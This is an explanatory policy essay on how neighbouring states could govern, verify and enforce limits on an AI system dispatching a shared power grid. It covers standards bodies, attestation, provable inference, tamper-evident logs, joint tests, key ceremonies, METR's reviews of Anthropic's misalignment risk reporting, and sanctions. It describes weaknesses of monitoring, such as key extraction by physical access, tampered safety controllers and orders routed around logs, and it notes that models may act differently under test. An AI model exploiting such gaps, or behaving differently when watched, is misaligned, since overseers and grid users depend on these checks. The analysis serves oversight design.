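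A country that only buys AI, but whose power grid is synchronised with its neighbour's, has a better claim to a vote on AI control of the shared grid than the makers of AI models do. It would have no place in a founding group limited to countries that build frontier models, but it would belong to a regional group of the countries on one grid. The regional group would be small enough to act and would contain most of those at risk. It could do little about the release of models, so it would have to complement a wider agreement.

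### Rules written by the companies they govern

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body modelled on Finra, the private organisation that regulates stockbrokers under government oversight. AI companies would fund it, and independent experts would hold most seats on its board. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, any model sold in the United States, wherever it came from, would have to pass them, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. In September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google to create a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

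Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* objects that the heads of three companies published most of a governance regime within five weeks, with no treaty and no vote. The companies understand the models best, and Hassabis would exempt start-ups and academic systems, which partly answers the worry that large firms want to burden small ones. But the tests would cover hacking, biological weapons and deception. A model could pass all of them and still, when running a power grid, keep too little power in reserve on a winter evening. Foreign grid companies might take American approval to mean that a model is safe in general, much as foreign regulators relied on the FAA's approval of the 737 MAX.

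Hassabis did not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit their models. Under his plan, it could at most keep them out of the American market, so a Chinese model could still run a grid in a third country. Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, argues that security comes from broad access to models rather than from barriers.

Any approval scheme may also reduce the number of suppliers if only a few companies can afford the tests. Bogantes Zamora and Finlay report that Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey warned the G20's finance ministers in 2026 that many financial institutions rely on the same few AI models and cloud providers, so one exploited weakness could spread quickly. None of the proposals would limit how many power grids may run on one model.

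### What it costs to wait

A government that accepts strict rules before its competitors do may lose money. Suppose an AI system that dispatches power on the grid would save a country $40 million a year in fuel, and international approval takes two years. Waiting for approval would cost the country $80 million. If a severe blackout costs $2 billion, the review is worth the delay as long as it lowers the chance of one by at least 4 percentage points.

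However, if half of the damage would fall on the neighbouring country, a host state that counts only its own losses will not wait for a review unless it lowers the chance by at least 8 percentage points. It will therefore skip some reviews that would benefit the two countries together. An agreement between them could correct this, for example by having the neighbour pay part of the 80 million.

Waiting would cost less than 80 million if the system advised dispatchers during the review, and it would let a country learn from the mistakes of countries that went first.

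American companies may be able to delay releasing new AI models without losing much of their lead over Chinese rivals. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies held each new model back for another six months to test it, Chinese developers would also have to wait longer to learn from it, so the gap might hardly change. Nobody has tried this policy, and the estimate applies better to delayed releases than to a halt in development. If the estimate is right, the United States could require longer tests without first getting China's agreement.

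That reasoning does not apply to a country that buys its AI. Its grid company gains nothing from making a rival wait, and its customers pay higher fuel bills during the delay. Such a country has the most to gain from tests others have already done, as long as somebody repeats the part that depends on its own grid.

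## How states could check and enforce a shared decision

Suppose two neighbouring countries that don't much trust each other have linked grids and agree on what an AI dispatcher may do. One country runs the system, but any blackout it caused would affect both. Nuclear inspectors can check a promise by measuring uranium, but no single measurement would show that a grid company is keeping to this agreement, so the other country would have to combine several kinds of evidence.

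### Permissions, and equipment that enforces them

The two countries first need a list of permissions precise enough that a breach would be obvious. For example, the list could allow the system to change output at twelve named power stations by up to 500 megawatts in total in any 15 minutes. It could forbid the system to switch the lines that cross the border, draw on the neighbour's reserves or alter its own limits.

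*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a form for such a list. Each deployment would get a digitally signed certificate stating its scope, conditions and expiry date, which the issuer could revoke after an incident. Grid equipment could then reject commands from a system whose certificate had lapsed. The proposed test for earning a certificate is less convincing. A system would have to reach a minimum score on each of five scales, one of them for the probability and severity of harm. Nuclear regulators found in 2024 that nobody could calculate the probability that an AI component would fail, so testers would lack the knowledge to justify a precise risk score.

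A list shows only what the two countries promised. Grid companies keep similar lists for staff and ordinary software, but no two countries are known to have agreed on one for AI on a shared grid. Casper and Mindermann's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, sets out ten principles, the first being to give an AI agent only the access it needs. It warns that the practices behind these principles differ greatly in maturity.

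A simple controller between the AI and the power stations could enforce the list by blocking any order that exceeds it. The AI must not be able to change the controller's settings. If the controller works, the neighbour knows the largest change the AI can make, whatever goes wrong inside the model. Engineers have used this kind of protective equipment for decades, but letting another country inspect it would be new.

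Such equipment protects people only if no one tampers with it. In 2017 attackers used malicious software named Triton to reach the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Each controller had a physical key switch that should have blocked new programming, but staff had left it in the position that allowed changes. The two countries could seal the switch or fit it with a sensor that reports its position to both.

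A controller also cannot supply an order that the AI failed to give. If the system holds too little power in reserve, there is no order to block, so a separate alarm would have to compare the reserves with an agreed minimum.

### Proof of which model is running

The neighbour also needs to know that the host state is running the version both countries approved. Remote attestation lets one computer prove to another what software it has loaded.

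The chip maker builds a secret signing key into each processor. When the machine starts, the processor computes a hash of each program and of the model's weights. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one digit of a file changes. The neighbouring state sends a random number, and the processor signs that number together with the hashes. The neighbour checks the signature against the chip maker's records and the hashes against those of the approved version. Because the random number is new each time, the host state cannot replay an old answer.

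Cloud companies already sell remote attestation, and some AI chips support it. It shows that a genuine chip loaded a particular model, but not that the model works well or that no second machine is also sending orders. It also relies on the chip maker, which may be in a country that one side distrusts.

Hardware attestation's worst weakness here is physical access. In October 2025 university researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted signing keys from current Intel and AMD processors with equipment costing under $1,000. The attacker has to open the machine, which most attackers cannot do, but the host state can because it owns the building.

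A newer method relies on mathematics instead of a chip's secret key. On 2 November 2026 Anthropic published FlashProve, a prototype that produces a cryptographic proof that a particular model wrote a given reply. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), outside evaluators otherwise have no way to confirm that the model they tested is the one a company serves. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights, without revealing the weights, then attaches a proof to each reply. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) points out that regulators could use such proofs to enforce a list of approved models.

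FlashProve was tested on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. On one high-end graphics chip, it handled about 110 tokens, or short pieces of text, per second. A request of 1,024 tokens, the most it accepts, therefore takes about nine seconds to prove. At that speed, it could only just keep up with a dispatcher system issuing one order every ten seconds. The proofs, at 19 megabytes each, would come to about 160 gigabytes a day.

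The 1,024-token limit is a bigger obstacle than the speed, because it allows only about 750 words, far too few to describe a national grid. Proving a reply also takes 70 to 95 times as much chip time as ordinary processing. The method works only on models that use only part of their network for each token, which rules out many of the small models that grid companies use.

Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, found a subtler problem in the technical documents. The proof covers a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers, but companies normally run models with decimal fractions. None of 192 stored replies produced in the ordinary way matched the whole-number version's first choice at every position. A failed check might therefore mean only that the operator had run the model as usual. Nobody maintains the code, and Anthropic has announced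 no commercial use. Still, an earlier system needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, so the method could become practical for short orders within a few years.

### Shared records and joint tests

Even with proof that the right model is running, the neighbour would need a record of which orders reached the power stations. Both countries could keep a log in which every entry includes the hash of the one before it, so that changing an old entry would change all the hashes after it. If the two control rooms exchange the latest hash every minute, neither can rewrite anything older than a minute without the other noticing. Web browsers already rely on public logs built on the same principle to detect false security certificates. Saparning would store the evidence behind each approval in this way.

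A log like this stops anyone from changing an entry later, but not from making a false entry or sending an order by a route that bypasses the log. The neighbour can check large entries against its own instruments. If the log shows output falling by 400 megawatts, the flow on the border lines should change at about the same moment. A 5-megawatt change would be too small to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations.

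Before an update to an AI dispatcher, engineers from both countries could run acceptance tests of the new version on a simulator of the two grids. The tests would build on existing practice, since grid companies already train dispatchers on simulators and European companies merge their grid models to calculate cross-border flows.

Showing that a system rarely makes dangerous mistakes can take more testing than people expect. If a system makes a dangerous mistake on one day in 1,000, the probability that it makes none in 3,000 simulated days is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if testers see none in 3,000 days, they can be 95% confident that dangerous mistakes happen less than about once in three years. Showing with the same confidence that they happen less than once in 30 years takes about 33,000 days without one. A hundred simulators running at ten times real speed could do that in 33 days, but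 testers would have to repeat the tests for each new version.

These figures hold only if the simulated days resemble real ones, including the rare winter evening when two power stations fail. The tests should also run for hours at a stretch, because a dispatcher's small errors could add up over an evening. In a paper of 13 November 2026, Anthropic argued that tests built on a single prompt may not reveal how models behave in real use, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. AI models may also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use.

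### Visits, reports and drills

Inspectors who visit a site can find problems that digital signatures don't reveal, such as a second cable from the AI computer to the power stations, a key switch in the wrong position, or a dispatcher who approves orders without reading them. They can also replace seals and compare the chips in the room with those that respond to attestation requests. However, these checks show only the site's condition on the day of the visit.

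*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes more extensive physical access. The agreement, led by the United States and China, aims to stop dangerous AI development even if the countries involved do not trust each other. Inspectors would at first have continuous access to large groups of AI chips, because the tamper-resistant mechanisms that might replace inspectors do not yet exist. The agreement would ban groups of more than 16 leading chips outside monitored sites. Eight such chips were enough to run the model in the FlashProve tests, so an undeclared AI dispatcher could run on few enough chips to stay within the limit. For a grid, inspectors would do better to trace the control lines from the power stations back to whatever sends the orders.

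Swift's overseers visit the company, and experts visit nuclear operators, but no two countries are known to inspect the AI in each other's control rooms.

Incident reports would give the neighbour the operator's own account of what went wrong, including faults that staff caught in time. An operator may stay silent, but aviation offers a partial remedy. Since 1976 American pilots and controllers have been able to report their mistakes confidentially, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report within ten days. An agreement between grid companies could likewise punish an operator more severely for hiding a fault than for having one. The EU's AI Act will require incident reports to go to the national authority, so the neighbour would need its own right to receive them.

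The last check is a drill in which dispatchers run the grid without the AI. A successful drill would prove only that the staff on duty could do so that day, in that weather. An operator that chose the date would probably pick a mild spring Sunday with its best staff working, so the neighbour could draw the date at random and give one day's notice. Some drills should fall in winter. Grid companies already practise restarting after a blackout, but nothing requires them to practise losing an AI dispatcher. A drill also tests whether anyone has the authority to switch the system off, which is legally uncertain in the United States when the owner does not cooperate.

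### Shared approval in practice: the internet's master key

The two countries also need a way to approve updates together so that neither can act alone. The internet has had one since 2010 for its root zone, the file at the top of the domain name system that tells computers where to find the records for endings such as .com or .de. Verisign, an American company, digitally signs the file with working keys so that computers can reject forged copies. Computers trust those keys only because they are signed with a master key managed by ICANN, a California non-profit that coordinates internet names.

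ICANN normally uses the master key four times a year, in ceremonies that alternate between two high-security sites and stream live on the internet. Each site has seven volunteers called crypto officers, whom ICANN chooses from different countries and from outside its own staff. At least three of the seven must take part. ICANN employees open the safes, and the officers then open their own deposit boxes and take out smart cards. Any three of the cards unlock the device that holds the master key, and the device then signs the working keys for the next three months. The rule requires three officers but not three nationalities, so the mix of countries depends on whom ICANN chooses.

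Another seven volunteers hold cards for restoring the master key from an encrypted backup if both sites lose their devices. Restoring it takes five of the seven. The first seven to hold these cards came from seven countries, including the United States, China, Britain and Burkina Faso.

Requiring a minimum number of officers protects against absence as well as abuse. If each officer has an 80% chance of being able to travel, at least three of seven can come 99.5% of the time, but all seven only 21% of the time. Even so, a ceremony in February 2020 had to wait for a locksmith to drill open a safe. That April, during the pandemic, officers sent their box keys to ICANN's staff and watched by video, and the staff signed nine months of keys instead of three. ICANN did this openly and with the officers' agreement, but for that ceremony its staff held the officers' keys as well as their own.

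Both sites are in the United States, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. American authorities could close the buildings or refuse the officers visas. They could also seize the device and drill open the boxes that hold the cards, which stay on site. Cameras and tamper-evident bags would probably expose the seizure, but the foreign officers could not stop it.

The officers also have no say over the contents of the root zone. They confirm that the right people signed the right keys, which is a much simpler task than judging an AI model.

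For the shared grid, each country could appoint five officers, and the protective controller would accept a new model only with signatures from any six of the ten. Since each country has only five officers, both would always have to consent. If each officer again has an 80% chance of attending, at least six would attend about 97% of the time. One person should be able to switch the system off. The equipment would be in the host state, as the root zone's equipment is in the United States, so the neighbour would still need seals and visits to know that the controller was checking the signatures.

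### What METR could learn about Anthropic in 2026

The signatures would mean little unless the officers had good evidence about the model, and experience with outside evaluators suggests that such evidence is hard to get. The best-documented case involves METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that assesses AI models and companies.

On 14 August, Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), which covered its models up to 15 July. One section covered misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "very low" in February and had since raised it to "low".

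In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called their October review "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge its reasoning but not check the facts behind it. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

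Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and much less because of Anthropic's training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have assumed.

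The main reassurance about a chatbot is that it may be too weak to cause a catastrophe. That would not apply to an AI dispatcher with authority over several thousand megawatts, which could cause a blackout from its first day. Reviewers would have to rely on evidence about the limits around the system and about its behaviour, the kinds of evidence that METR found weakest at Anthropic.

METR had much better access for its second review, published on 5 November, which covered the risk that AI would speed up Anthropic's own research. For about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, Anthropic gave METR internal data and let it interview staff, as Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated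 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Deeper access gave METR a firmer basis for its conclusions, but METR could publish less of what it learned. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, though METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR as saying that some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk were redacted. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on those findings. Companies have legitimate secrets, but a neighbouring country could hardly accept this arrangement. Its officers would need to see the unredacted findings in confidence.

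On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have nearly the same internal access as its own risk assessors, with company computers and desks. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that Anthropic has no veto over their published risk analysis. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that banks get whole teams of examiners and that six people cannot audit a leading AI laboratory. Bank examiners also have legal authority, whereas METR's access depends on Anthropic's consent.

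METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it free use of their models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the AI agents they use internally. Four rivals let the same outsiders examine them, which suggests that two grid companies in friendly countries could do the same. Neither arrangement covered a customer's control room, where most of the checks on an AI dispatcher would have to take place.

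### Making a breach expensive

Checks deter cheating only if the penalty, multiplied by the chance of being caught, exceeds the gain. Suppose a grid company could save $10 million a year by letting its AI exceed the agreed limits. If a neighbouring state would detect the breach in one year out of five, the penalty must be more than $50 million to deter the company. If, with better logs, it would detect the breach in four years out of five, anything above $12.5 million is enough. Better checks therefore allow smaller penalties to work, which matters because states rarely agree to large ones.

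The neighbour's most direct response is to reduce the power flowing across the border or cut the link. It can do this quickly, without anyone's permission unless its contracts or regional rules require it, but it also loses cheap imports and emergency help. A permanent break takes much longer. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania agreed in 2018 to leave the grid they shared with Russia but did so only in February 2025, after projects costing about €1.6 billion.

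A country that punished a neighbour by keeping it out of a joint electricity market while their lines stayed connected could make a blackout more likely for both. For years the EU left Switzerland out of its joint electricity market because the two sides had no agreement on electricity. Power traded between Switzerland's neighbours still crossed Swiss lines, and the Swiss grid company warned that these unplanned flows made its grid harder to run.

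States could also restrict the developer's access to their markets. Scholars have proposed shutting uncertified countries out of trade in AI, but two neighbours could take a smaller step, such as barring a developer from their control rooms if it helped an operator evade the limits. That would give a company that wants to keep selling to both a reason to comply. The ban would be unfair if the operator had widened the permissions without the developer's knowledge, so the log should record who made each change.

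Damages are better targeted, because the company responsible pays the people it harmed. The two grid companies could agree to have arbitrators in a third country settle claims. Under a 1958 convention, courts in more than 170 countries enforce arbitrators' awards, so the winner can pursue the loser's assets almost anywhere. The logs would provide the evidence, and a deposit in a neutral bank would spare the winner a search for assets. The main limit is that a blackout can cost billions, more than many grid companies could pay. The money would also arrive long after hospitals needed power.

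Insurers could act earlier by refusing cover or charging more unless a company keeps tamper-evident logs and passes its drills. But a state-owned grid company may not need insurance.

Publicity is the easiest way to enforce the decision. The two countries could agree that a joint panel will publish any breach after a fixed period for repairs, leaving out details that would help an attacker. The host state's own citizens would have reason to pay attention, because a blackout would affect them too. This works less well where the government controls the press, and people would soon stop paying attention if the panel announced every trivial fault.

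### Which tools a powerful state would feel

| Tool | Small host state | Powerful host state |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting or limiting the link | Severe if it imports much of its power | Slight, and it can retaliate in other areas |
| Closing a market | Serious even if one large neighbour does it | Serious only if many large buyers act together |
| Damages | Its grid company pays, up to what it owns | Works if its own courts or foreign assets are within reach |
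| Insurance | Private companies may be unable to operate | Little effect on a company that the state backs |
| Publicity | May frighten lenders and trading partners | Works mainly through its own voters and companies |

Ontario used the first tool in March 2025, during a trade dispute with the United States, when it put a 25% surcharge on the electricity it sold to Michigan, Minnesota and New York. President Trump threatened to double tariffs on Canadian steel and aluminium, and Ontario suspended the surcharge the next day. The dispute had nothing to do with safety, but a province complaining about an AI dispatcher in New York would face the same imbalance, because the larger country can retaliate in any area where the smaller one depends on it.

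Sanctions would be similarly weak against the United States or China. Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition led by those two countries could bring in reluctant countries with benefits and, where necessary, economic sanctions. That is plausible for most countries, but if one of the two leaders broke the agreement, only the other would be strong enough to punish it. The violator's small neighbours would have to rely on the other leader caring about their grids.

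A powerful state is more likely to respond to pressure from inside than to threats from foreign governments. If it writes the agreed limits into its own law, its regulators can fine a grid company that breaks them, and its citizens can sue. The United States already enforces reliability standards that Canadian companies help to write. A government can repeal such a law, but it has to do so openly, and its own grid companies may object if their foreign partners limit trade in response.

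A small country can also make itself less vulnerable without its neighbour's consent by installing converters that pass power across the border as direct current. The converters let each grid keep its own frequency and limit the flow between them. Québec connects to its neighbours mainly in this way, and it kept its power in August 2003, when a blackout hit about 50 million people in Ontario and the north-eastern United States. This protection does not depend on anyone detecting a breach or being willing to punish it. But converter stations are expensive, and the country loses some of the automatic help it would get from sharing a frequency with its neighbour.
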